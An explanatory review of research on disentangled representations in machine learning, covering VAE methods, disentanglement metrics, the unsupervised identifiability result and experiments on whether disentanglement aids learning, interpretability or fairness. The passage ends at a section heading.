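# Do disentangled representations make machine learning more interpretable or fairer?

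## What a disentangled representation is and how disentanglement is measured

A disentangled representation encodes data so that separate numbers stand for separate properties of what the data show. From a picture of a red ball on a table, a model might compute one number for the ball's size, another for its colour and two more for its position. Most neural networks also turn pictures into lists of numbers, but each number tends to change with several properties at once, so a person learns little from any single one. Since the 2010s, researchers have argued that disentangled representations should be easier for people to understand. They have also argued that these representations should lead to fairer predictions, since a system could leave out the part that tracks, say, a person's sex. But when Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compared methods across more than 12,000 trained models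 in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, they knew of no earlier work that compellingly showed the representations to be useful. They named interpretability and fairness among the most promising areas to investigate.

A *factor of variation* is a property that differs between data points and helped to generate them, such as shape, position or lighting. A model's *representation*, or *code*, is the list of numbers it computes from an input, and each number is a *latent variable*, or *latent*. The model learns its latents from data, whereas the factors are properties of the world or of the program that drew the pictures. A code is *disentangled* if each latent depends on at most one factor, and *entangled* if some latents depend on several.

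That definition is one of several. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, found no widely agreed definition. Of the two most common, one requires each latent to depend on a single factor, and the other requires each factor to affect a single latent. A representation in which two latents both track size and nothing else meets the first requirement but not the second. The list of factors is also partly a human choice. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by red, green and blue. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, point out that a model that learns one of these schemes scores lower if the evaluator assumed the other.

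### Variational autoencoders

Most of the methods modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network in two halves. The encoder takes an input $x$ and gives, for each latent, a mean and a variance, which together describe a bell curve of plausible values. The decoder takes one value from each curve and tries to rebuild $x$. Training adjusts both halves to maximise, on average over the data,

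$$\mathbb{E}_{q(c|x)}[\log p(x|c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the list of latents, $q(c|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over them, $p(x|c)$ is the decoder's distribution over inputs, and $p(c)$ is a simple fixed distribution, usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so it penalizes the information that the latents carry. After training, people normally use the means of the encoder's distribution as the representation and ignore the variances.

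The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes one thing. It multiplies the charge by a number β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(c|x)}[\log p(x|c)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Disentanglement work uses larger values, up to 16 in the 2019 comparison. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the intuition that when a model is penalized heavily for the information it encodes, recovering the factors is the most efficient way to compress the data and still reconstruct it well.

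Raising β also removes information about the input from the latents. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the 2019 study, splits the average KL term into the mutual information between input and latents (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and the distance between the overall distribution of codes, $q(c)$, and $p(c)$. Raising β reduces both. Two later methods target only the dependence between latents. FactorVAE adds a penalty on the *total correlation*, $\mathrm{KL}(q(c)\,\|\,\prod_j q(c_j))$, which is zero exactly when the latents are statistically independent, and estimates it with a second network trained to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. β-TCVAE penalises the same quantity but estimates it directly from the samples in each training batch.

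### Scoring a code

The oldest way to check for disentanglement is visual inspection. In a *latent traversal*, a researcher varies one latent, holds the others fixed and inspects the images that the decoder produces. If only the size of the object changes, that latent probably encodes size. Nobody can do this for thousands of models, so the field relies on *disentanglement scores*, which measure how closely latents and known factors match one to one.

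DCI Disentanglement, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018, is one of the two that matter most here. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the exact recipe. Train a predictor, such as a random forest, to estimate each of the $K$ known factors from the latents, and read off $R_{ij}$, the importance of latent $i$ for predicting factor $j$. Divide each latent's importances by their sum to get shares $P_{ij}$ that add up to one. The score of latent $i$ is then

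$$D_i = 1 - H_K(P_i), \qquad H_K(P_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

$H_K$ is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread, and taking the logarithm to base $K$ keeps it between 0 and 1. $D_i$ is 1 for a latent that matters for only one factor and 0 for a latent that matters equally for all factors. The overall score is the weighted average $D = \sum_i \rho_i D_i$, where $\rho_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total importance, so latents that no predictor uses do not count.

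In an example with two latents and two factors, the first latent has importances (0.9, 0.1) and the second has (0.5, 0.5). The first latent's entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469, so $D_1$ ≈ 0.53. The second latent's entropy is 1, so $D_2$ = 0. Each latent carries half of the total importance, so the code scores 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.27. The full method first rescales the importances so that they sum to one for each factor, but this example omits that step. The score falls steeply near the top of the scale, so a latent with nine-tenths of its importance on one factor scores only 0.53.

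*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes this steepness. It argues that entropy can heavily penalize a latent that reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, even though this is the desired behavior, because the small leftovers are spread evenly. In its counterexample, a well-separated code scores only 0.6.

A low score also doesn't show that information is missing. Suppose a code is a linear mixture of the factors in which every latent holds the same amount of information about every factor. As Eastwood and colleagues note, a simple linear predictor recovers all the factors from it perfectly, yet $D$ = 0. They measure *informativeness* separately, as how well a sufficiently powerful predictor can recover the factors from the code, however the code arranges them. The distinction matters when someone reports that disentangled codes do better at a task, because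 those codes may simply contain more information.

The other main score is the Mutual Information Gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the two latents with the highest mutual information with that factor, subtracts the second value from the first, and divides by the factor's entropy so that the result lies between 0 and 1. MIG is the average of these results over all factors. It is therefore lower when a factor is spread over several latents, whereas DCI Disentanglement is lower when a latent serves several factors. Two latents that both copy size and nothing else would each get the highest DCI Disentanglement score, but the gap for size would be zero. In practice the two scores usually rank models similarly. Locatello and colleagues found them strongly correlated in 2019, although agreement among the wider set of scores varied between data sets.

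Computing either score requires the true factors for thousands of examples. Photographs seldom come with these, so the field relies on computer-generated images. dSprites contains simple white shapes that vary in form, size, orientation and position. Shapes3D shows a single solid object in a coloured room, and Cars3D shows rendered cars from different angles. The factors in such datasets are also independent, or nearly so, because the designers include every combination. In fruit, however, shape and colour are correlated. Almudévar and Ortega observe that yellow bananas are common but yellow strawberries are not, so even a latent that encodes only shape carries information about colour. Such correlations make scores that assume independence hard to interpret, in addition to affecting training.

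### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the axes

Researchers originally hoped to learn disentangled codes *unsupervised*, from the pictures alone. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data.

Suppose a program draws discs using two factors, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, both measured as deviations from the average, and suppose they are independent standard Gaussians. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

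$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A high $u_1$ means a large, bright disc, and a high $u_2$ means a small, bright one. Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$, which is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second program could draw $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, rotate them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and pass these to the first program's drawing routine. It would produce the same discs with the same frequencies.

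A model whose latents match $z_1$ and $z_2$ is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the pictures. If the second program made them, each latent mixes both factors equally, and the model's DCI score is 0. More pictures would not show which program was used, because both programs produce the same distribution of pictures. People would call size and brightness the natural pair, but that preference does not come from the distribution.

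The theorem generalises this to two or more factors with any distribution, uniform as well as Gaussian, in which the factors are independent and have a density. For every such distribution there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$ almost everywhere. The proof reuses the rotation by stretching each factor separately until it is Gaussian, applying a rotation or reflection that mixes all the axes, and then undoing the stretching.

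The impossibility result concerns methods that must work for any data, so it leaves two ways to find the right axes. A method with an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, may find them if that preference happens to fit how the data arose. The other way is supervision, which can be light. Locatello and colleagues suggest labels for a limited number of examples, or weaker hints such as groups of images that share a factor. For the discs, a few pairs that differ only in size would be enough to tell the axes apart.

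### What happened in training

Locatello and colleagues tested whether the biases of existing methods were good enough by training six VAE variants, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image sets. They trained each variant with six regularisation strengths (the weight on its extra penalty, such as β) and 50 random seeds, which fix a network's random starting point. They kept the architecture, optimiser and number of latents the same throughout.

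The choice of objective, which the papers proposing these methods had focused on, explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. Often, a run with a good seed and a badly chosen regularisation strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a well-chosen strength.

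This would matter less if one could identify the good runs. The team found no consistent relation between the disentanglement scores and quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation. They also tried choosing settings on one labelled data set and using them on another. The chosen setting matched or beat a randomly picked model 59.3% of the time on a new data set with the same disentanglement metric, and 54.9% of the time when the metric also changed. Even on the same data set and metric, with only a new seed, the figure was 80.7%.

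As regularisation grew, the values sampled from the encoder's bell curves became less correlated, as the penalties' designers intended. But people use the vector of means as the representation, and the correlation among the means often went up, which helps to explain the disappointing results.

The study used mostly synthetic images with few factors, all of them independent, and every model had the same convolutional architecture and ten latents. Its authors list these limits. The results show that the methods of 2019 were unreliable even under these fairly favorable conditions.

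Within months, Duan and colleagues at DeepMind responded to the point about selection with a method that needs no labels. They reasoned that disentangled codes should resemble one another, apart from the order and sign of the latents, while codes can be entangled in many different ways. So they trained many models from different random seeds, compared their codes in pairs and preferred the models whose codes were most similar to the others. On 3,600 models trained on dSprites and Shapes3D, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from label-based scores, or 0.60 when each model was compared across all settings. The label-based scores correlated with one another at 0.67, so the result is respectable and qualifies the finding that good runs cannot be picked out without labels. However, the method needs a batch of trained models, cannot identify a single good model among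 bad ones, and does not penalise a code that omits some factors.

### What later theory has added

The agreement between seeds is puzzling because the VAE's Gaussian $p(c)$ is the same in every direction. By the rotation argument, it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes, yet some VAEs find the right ones. Duan and colleagues relied on an explanation from Michal Rolinek and others, which is that the encoder gives each latent its own variance and allows no correlation between latents for a given input. During training, this pushes the decoder towards a state in which small changes to different latents move the image in perpendicular directions.

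Recent work has turned that accident into theory. A model is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its latents up to harmless changes, such as reordering them or rescaling each one. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that each factor moves the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others, along with some technical conditions. They prove that independent factors are then identifiable without labels if at most one of them is Gaussian. Correlated factors are also identifiable if each has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. The first result rightly excludes the two Gaussian factors in the disc example, since rotating them can leave perpendicular directions perpendicular.

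This reads better as an example of what the 2019 theorem requires, an explicit assumption about how data arise, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the impossibility claim. Their experiments support the assumption's importance. On simulated data, models without the perpendicularity constraint fitted just as well as constrained models but failed to recover the factors, which the constrained models often recovered almost perfectly. When they replaced the β-VAE's encoder distribution with a more flexible one that removes the perpendicular tendency, its DCI score on Shapes3D dropped from 0.53 to 0.18. However, the simulated data were built to satisfy the assumption, and it is still unknown whether the properties people care about affect real photographs in this way. The standard methods also remained unstable, with the β-VAE's score of 0.53 having a spread of 0.30 across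 ten seeds.

Other papers relax different parts of the set-up. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives identifiability from how factors act on the data, with minimal assumptions about how the factors are distributed. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) aims for partial recovery and studies when a model can separate the latents shared by two groups of observations, or those specific to one group, from the rest. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) defines disentanglement around each data point instead of assuming a single global map from factors to data. This approach could suit large pretrained networks, but the tests so far use controlled problems with known sources.

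The most practical of the recent contributions, *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026), separates two meanings of "identifiable". A code is statistically identifiable if retraining yields the same code again, and structurally identifiable if that code also matches the true factors. Agreement between seeds is evidence only of statistical identifiability. To establish structural identifiability, the paper assumes independent, non-Gaussian factors and a generating process that roughly preserves distances. Under those conditions, a plain autoencoder with no special penalty can match the true factors after one standard follow-up step, independent component analysis, which rotates the latents until they are as independent as possible. Averaged over four benchmarks, this step raised a score for how far each latent encodes only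 one factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. On MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a real robot arm, it reached only 0.44, behind β-TCVAE's 0.51. In all these comparisons, the researchers still used the true factors to choose which trained models to report.

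## What would count as a concrete benefit

Locatello and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the field lacked concrete examples of useful disentangled representations. They knew that other researchers had already used β-VAEs and similar models on a variety of tasks with good results, but they discounted these results because it was unclear to them whether disentanglement was the cause. A β-VAE also compresses its input and learns from unlabelled pictures before the task begins, and either of these could explain a good result.

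This objection leads to an exact definition of benefit. Suppose a disentangled code $c$ and an entangled code $c'$ can each be computed from the other, so they hold the same information and differ only in how they arrange it. Let $M$ be an outcome that people care about, such as the share of questions about a model that a person answers correctly. The benefit of disentanglement for that outcome is $M(c) - M(c')$.

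Whether the arrangement matters depends on what the code is used for. In the earlier example of discs that vary in size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, the rotated code $(u_1, u_2)$ holds the same information as $(z_1, z_2)$, so someone can use either whole code to predict size. But someone who wants to delete size can do so completely by dropping $z_1$, whereas dropping $u_1$ leaves $u_2 = (z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The correlation between $u_2$ and size is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ (about −0.71), so half of the variance in size is still predictable.

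### Learning from fewer labels

Locatello and colleagues tested a benefit that researchers had long claimed, which is that disentangled codes let a system learn a downstream task from fewer labelled examples. The reasoning is that if each factor has its own latent, a predictor only has to find the latent that matters. For each of their trained models, they kept the code fixed and trained simple predictors to recover the true factors from it. One kind of predictor was logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the latents. The other was gradient boosted trees, a collection of small decision trees that each split the data on one latent at a time. They then computed

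$$\text{statistical efficiency} = \frac{\text{accuracy with 100 labels}}{\text{accuracy with 10,000 labels}}.$$

If disentangled codes needed fewer labels, this ratio should have risen with the disentanglement score, but it did not do so reliably. In the longer 2020 version of the study, Locatello and colleagues noted a partial exception. With boosted trees, codes with higher DCI Disentanglement and MIG scores had higher ratios on Shapes3D and, to some extent, on Cars3D.

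The ratio can rank a worse code above a better one. A code that gives 30% accuracy with 100 labels and 32% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.94, while a code that gives 70% and 90% has a ratio of 0.78, although it is far more accurate at both sizes. In the study, some models had high ratios on the noisiest image sets because their codes were poor however many labels the predictor had.

The choice of predictor also affects whether such a test can find anything. Suppose that $R$ is a rotation that mixes all the latents, so that $c' = Rc$. A logistic regression with weights $w$ on $c$ has an exact counterpart with weights $w' = Rw$ on $c'$, because

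$$w' \cdot c' = (Rw)\cdot(Rc) = w \cdot c \quad\text{and}\quad \|w'\| = \|w\|.$$

If training penalises the sum of squared weights, which is the usual default, this predictor makes identical predictions from a disentangled code and a rotation of it, however many labels it has, so disentanglement gives it no advantage over the rotated code. Trees, however, need many extra splits when a factor is spread over several latents, and the exception on Shapes3D did appear with trees. This can only be part of the explanation, because trained models differ by more than a rotation.

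*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) gives a more general condition. Disentangled codes can improve generalisation when the task needs only a fraction of the factors and the predictor is sparse, meaning that training pushes it to use few latents. Such a predictor benefits if two latents out of ten hold everything relevant, but not if the same information is spread over all ten.

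Locatello and colleagues noted several caveats. Their models did not reliably become disentangled, so models trained with some labels might give a different result. They tried only one simple kind of task and did not test interpretability or fairness. In 2020 they added that disentanglement is mostly about how a representation stores information, so tasks that explicitly rely on this structure should benefit more than the recovery of single factors. One of their two examples was abstract visual reasoning.

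### Abstract visual reasoning

The evidence came from van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*. Two of its four authors, Francesco Locatello and Olivier Bachem, had also worked on the sceptical study. In a summary published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, the reviewers called the result important because people had mostly assumed that disentangled representations were useful.

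The task resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and picks the missing picture from six candidates. In each row, one to three factors stay constant. If wall colour and shape are constant within each of the first two rows, and the last row begins with two pictures of a cylinder in front of a blue wall, the answer must also show a cylinder in front of a blue wall. The wrong candidates break the pattern in at least one factor, so the solver has to compare pictures factor by factor.

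Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 models, one for each combination of six VAE variants, six regularisation strengths, five random seeds and two image sets (modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D). They then trained ten reasoning networks on each model's codes, 3,600 in all. These networks compare the pictures in pairs and add up the results to score each candidate.

Early in training, the networks given more disentangled codes were more accurate. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which measure how a code behaves when one factor stays fixed and the others vary, predicted accuracy best. DCI Disentanglement predicted it somewhat less well, and MIG only weakly. The advantage faded with training. After 100,000 steps, no disentanglement score correlated strongly with accuracy, and the model's reconstruction error had become a better predictor.

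"Few samples" is relative here. Each training step used 32 new puzzles, so the earliest measurement, at 1,000 steps, came after 32,000 puzzles, and the advantage lasted until about 640,000. The study shows that networks learn faster from disentangled codes, but not that they can learn from a handful of examples. Locatello and other colleagues later repeated the experiment on Shapes3D in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), with models that learned from pairs of images sharing some factors. The benefit again appeared only at low sample sizes.

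Van Steenkiste and colleagues had reasons to credit the way the codes arranged information, rather than how much they contained. Most models reconstructed their images well, so the information was evidently present. Among the more accurate half of the reasoning networks, better reconstruction brought little further gain, while the FactorVAE score still predicted early accuracy. But a decoder is a deep network that can recover information from almost any arrangement, so good reconstruction doesn't show how easily a simpler network could use the same code. Van Steenkiste and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew how far disentanglement scores also reflect the ease of reading factors from a code.

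### Disentanglement or informativeness

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) addressed this confound in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. They trained 360 disentangling VAEs and 360 models with BYOL, a method that trains a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same picture, such as one cropped and one recoloured. BYOL does not encourage each latent to represent a single factor. On each model's codes they trained five reasoning networks of the earlier design and five Transformers, a more general architecture, making 7,200 reasoning networks in total. The table gives the best average accuracy for each combination. MED is a relative of DCI Disentanglement that allows comparisons between codes of different lengths, and its two values are for the best code for the relation network and the best code for the Transformer.

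| Image set | Code | Accuracy, relation network | Accuracy, Transformer | MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Disentangling VAE | 84.8% | 87.0% | 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Shapes3D | BYOL | 87.1% | 88.0% | 0.13 / 0.12 |
| Modified dSprites | Disentangling VAE | 68.7% | 66.4% | 0.29 / 0.29 |
| Modified dSprites | BYOL | 72.2% | 78.1% | 0.13 / 0.13 |

On Shapes3D, the differences in accuracy are small compared with the spread between networks, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie. BYOL did not learn more slowly either. Disentanglement is therefore unnecessary for this task. We can't tell from this comparison whether it helps, because the codes were not equally informative. On Shapes3D, a linear predictor recovered the factors with 96.6% accuracy from the average BYOL code and 78.0% from the average VAE code. The BYOL codes were also long, at 32 to 256 latents.

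Among the VAEs, Nai and colleagues measured informativeness as the accuracy of a logistic regression that predicts the factors, and correlated it with reasoning accuracy on Shapes3D. After 1,000 steps, the correlation with reasoning accuracy was 0.57 for informativeness and 0.56 for the FactorVAE score. After 5,000 steps, it was 0.91 for informativeness, 0.62 for the FactorVAE score, 0.19 for DCI Disentanglement and 0.04 for MIG. The FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores also correlated with informativeness itself, at 0.65 and 0.67, compared with 0.25 for DCI Disentanglement and 0.06 for MIG. So the scores that had seemed to provide the best evidence for disentanglement were also the ones most strongly correlated with informativeness.

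Van Steenkiste and colleagues used a similar measure and found a weaker correlation with reasoning. Nai and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's use of a separate yes-or-no classifier for each value of a factor, which underestimates how well a linear predictor can recover the factor from the code. A single classifier over all the values gives higher accuracy on the same codes and a stronger correlation with reasoning.

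To isolate disentanglement, they adjusted each score for informativeness. For every code, they found the five other codes with the closest linear accuracy and subtracted their average score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in N} \text{score}_i,$$

where $N$ is the set of five neighbours. A positive value means that a code is more disentangled than others that are about equally informative. After 1,000 steps, the adjusted scores still correlated with reasoning accuracy, at between 0.09 and 0.28. After 5,000 steps, the correlations lay between −0.07 and 0.10. Disentanglement gave a small head start, which was gone by the time the networks had seen 160,000 puzzles.

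Nai and colleagues conclude that informativeness explains the benefits that earlier studies had credited to disentanglement. That goes a little too far, because their measure of informativeness partly depends on how a code arranges its information. They chose a linear predictor after finding that a more powerful neural network recovered the factors about equally well from different codes, so its accuracy did not separate good codes from bad. This suggests that the codes differed less in how much information they contained than in how easily a linear predictor could extract it. Matching codes on linear accuracy would then also remove any advantage that disentanglement brings by making factors easier to extract.

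For abstract reasoning, it helps if a weighted sum of latents can recover each factor, but also giving each factor its own latent adds little. A rotated code has the first property without the second. This result weakens the case for disentanglement as a general aid to learning, but it doesn't settle whether disentanglement helps interpretability, since a person who looks at one latent at a time isn't computing weighted sums over all of them.

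The confound could get worse if disentanglement metrics also assess informativeness, as *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) argues they should. A combined score is sensible for grading a code overall, since a perfectly separated code that omits half the factors is of little use, but it can't show whether separation itself helps.

### Tests that change the code deliberately

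Most of the recent work on usefulness concerns *compositional generalisation*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar factors, such as a purple cone after training on purple cubes and green cones. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites some studies in which disentanglement and compositional generalisation did not go together and others that found gains in specific settings. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed or limited. It examines what a model's codes must look like if the model does generalise this way, and concludes that they must represent factors linearly, along perpendicular directions. Those directions need not line up with single latents, so rotation preserves this property too.

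Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, supplying a disentangled code instead of having the network learn one. They gave a network the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a blurred spot, in separate inputs, and trained it to draw the spot. In the training pictures, the spot appeared only within a square ring around the centre, so the network saw every horizontal position and every vertical position, but not the combinations that put the spot in the middle. When given one of those combinations, it drew several spots, blending training pictures that shared one coordinate with the requested position. Measurements inside the network showed that successive layers mixed the two coordinates together again.

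The network succeeded when Liang and colleagues changed its architecture or training data so that it had to turn each coordinate into its own pattern in the picture before combining the patterns. Even a perfectly disentangled code is therefore not enough by itself, because the benefit depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The experiment used a toy task, and its main version had no entangled code for comparison, so it cannot show whether disentanglement helped.

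*FlowComposer* (2026) reports a positive result on recognising unfamiliar pairings of an attribute and an object in photographs. Its baseline contains a module, the disentangler, meant to send attribute information down one branch and object information down another. When the researchers removed this module but kept the rest of the network and the training procedure the same, accuracy fell on all the data sets. This is the right kind of experiment because it changes only one component. But with or without the module, a predictor could still identify the attribute from the object branch, and the object from the attribute branch, far better than chance. So the module improves accuracy, but perhaps not by separating attribute information from object information.

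In 2026, Cunningham wrote that generative approaches to disentanglement had still not consistently produced useful codes in practice. He contrasted them with self-supervised models, which, like BYOL, learn from unlabelled data. These models are useful for downstream tasks and often show some signs of disentanglement, although they were not designed for it.

### What a convincing demonstration needs

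These experiments suggest six conditions. The first is a *matched comparison* between a disentangled code and an equally informative entangled one. Without it, a better outcome may only mean that one code contains more information, as with BYOL's codes and the VAEs'. The simplest way to get a matched pair is to multiply a disentangled code by a random rotation. This preserves all the information, the number of latents and the accuracy of any linear predictor, and changes only which latents hold what. Researchers who have to compare separately trained models should match them using a powerful predictor and report linear accuracy separately, so that readers can see whether the codes differ in the information they contain or in how easily a linear predictor can extract it.

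Researchers should also vary disentanglement on purpose. In a collection of trained VAEs, a stronger penalty can change the disentanglement score, the amount of information and the quality of reconstruction together, and the random seed also changes them. A correlation across such models can't show which of these produced the outcome. The adjustment by Nai and colleagues addresses only the one alternative explanation they measured. Experimenters can rule out many more by rotating a code, or by switching a component on and off and checking that the separation changed.

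A study also has to measure the benefit it claims. If the claim is that people understand disentangled codes better, the study has to test their understanding, for example by asking them to predict what a model will do. If the claim is about fairness, it has to measure how predictions or errors differ between groups. Another disentanglement score isn't enough, because it only confirms that the training worked. These scores can also easily mislead. *GDLAM* (2026), a model that learns codes for robot actions, beats its rivals by a wide margin on three disentanglement metrics, but the evaluation treats its code as four blocks and each rival's as a single block. A single block that covers every part of an action can hardly look well separated. The paper also examines whether splitting the code makes it less informative about the action. That kind of loss deserves more attention. *Are Representation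 Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) points out that earlier work had linked disentanglement to worse performance on downstream tasks, and that researchers on recommendation systems had barely explored this trade-off.

A fourth requirement is that the benefit appear on real data with correlated factors. Success on image sets with independent factors is weak evidence of success on data where age is correlated with illness, or income with postcode, and such properties matter when a system makes decisions about people. The format of the data also matters. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) finds that current disentangling VAEs, although effective on images, may be ineffective on tabular data, the form in which banks and hospitals keep many of their records.

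This condition is hard to combine with the first two. The same paper notes that in most real applications nobody can define the true factors precisely, which rules out the usual scores. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) had no factor annotations for its microscope images, so it adapted a model to them and then scored the model on a synthetic set of textured shapes. This is a reasonable check on whether the model kept its earlier structure, but it can't show that the model represents the microscope images in a disentangled way. A better compromise is to use real data in which people have recorded at least the few factors that the claim is about.

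The choice of model must not depend on labels that a user would not have. Picking the best of fifty training runs by its disentanglement score shows that a good model exists but, as Locatello and colleagues pointed out in 2019, doesn't help a practitioner find it. If a user does have the labels, the rival methods should get them too, and with enough labels it may be easier to train a predictor for each factor directly. However, in the weakly supervised experiment on abstract reasoning, the training loss, which needs no factor labels, strongly predicted which codes would do well with few samples.

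Finally, the disentangled code has to beat the simplest method that does the same job. Comparing it with a rotated code isolates the effect of arrangement, but nobody would choose to use a rotated code, so beating one doesn't make a method worth adopting. BYOL was a stronger test for abstract reasoning because a practitioner might use it. Sometimes the obvious baseline is simpler, like the plain autoencoder plus independent component analysis with which Nelson and colleagues slightly outperformed the β-VAE. For a claim about understanding, the baseline might be a short list of properties that people have labelled by hand, and for a claim about fairness, an ordinary predictor with a direct correction to its outputs.

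## Why separated factors might be easier to understand, and where the argument can fail

Researchers often call disentangled representations interpretable without saying what they mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that machine learning researchers seek interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and that many papers never define it. Three meanings matter here. A person may be able to name what a latent stands for, such as an object's size; predict how changing a latent will change the picture; or use the latents to judge or correct a decision, for instance by noticing that a loan model relies on something irrelevant.

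A person can have one of these abilities without another. Someone who has watched a traversal a few times may be able to predict how changing a latent will alter a face, but not have a word for it. Someone else may know that a latent stands for age without knowing how a deep network uses it.

Disentangled representations should be easier to understand mainly because each latent should track only one property, so a person could name it and predict what changing it would do. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) calls a representation interpretable if a person can predict how a change in the picture would change the code, and how a change in the code would change the picture. In a graphics program, anyone can picture a chair after its angle changes by 90°, but hardly anyone could picture the effect of changing one latent in an ordinary autoencoder. Understanding the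 latents is not enough to judge a decision, because the decision also depends on the predictor that uses them.

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, knew of no earlier work that compared disentanglement scores with people's understanding. Until then the case rested on an argument, which needs five premises:

1. The data have separable factors.
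2. Training recovers them.
3. They match human concepts.
4. A person can grasp one latent at a time.
5. A person who understands the latents understands the decision built on them.

### Separable factors in the data

Whitney describes videos of a room with both sunlight and electric lamps. Either light can change without the other, so it makes sense to give each its own latent variable. Many other properties do not vary independently. Hair length and gender are clearly different concepts, as Simon and colleagues point out, but they are correlated, so a method designed to find statistically independent factors won't necessarily separate them.

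Simon and colleagues reply by no longer requiring factors to be statistically independent. Instead, they define factors by the conditions they used in their proof for correlated factors. Under this definition, each factor is like a slider that can move anywhere in its range, whatever the values of the other factors. Altitude and temperature meet this definition even though they are correlated, because someone can heat a room on a mountain.

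This allows many everyday concepts to count as factors, but which ones count depends on the data someone has collected. For a ball on a rectangular field, the distances along the two sides pass the test. Its distance and angle from the centre do not, because the ball can get further from the centre towards a corner than towards a side. On a curved stretch of running track the result reverses, and the coordinates that pass are the distance from the centre of the bend and the angle around it. In either case, a person may still prefer to think in the coordinates that fail.

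Some concepts cannot be varied independently. Marconato, Passerini and Teso note in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) that the colour of hot metal depends on its temperature. People still understand both concepts, partly because they know how one affects the other. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) objects more broadly that disentanglement measures assume that the true factors are known and that each ideally takes up a single dimension, and that neither assumption holds for complex human concepts learned from natural data.

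### Recovering the factors

Even when the factors are separable, training may not find them. Locatello and colleagues showed that unlabelled data alone do not determine which latent axes match the factors. If the learned axes are rotated so that two latents each mix wall colour with floor colour, a person who varies either one sees both colours change.

The best reply that doesn't need labels is in *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021). People notice at once that such mixed changes are less natural, and Zhu and colleagues looked for a way to compute this difference. They started from a code with one latent for wall colour and one for floor colour, and gradually rotated the axes. At each angle they moved along one axis in small steps, used an image-recognition network to measure the difference between each picture and the next, and added up the differences. The total reached its low points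 when the axes lined up with the two colours.

Zhu and colleagues built a score on this idea and computed it for 1,800 of the dSprites models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. Its rank correlation with DCI Disentanglement was 0.44 overall and 0.72 among models that used more than four latents. A preference for visually simple changes can therefore partly replace labels, at least on images as plain as these. But Zhu and colleagues accept that it gives no basis for choosing between equally simple schemes, such as the different ways of describing colour.

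### Factors and human concepts

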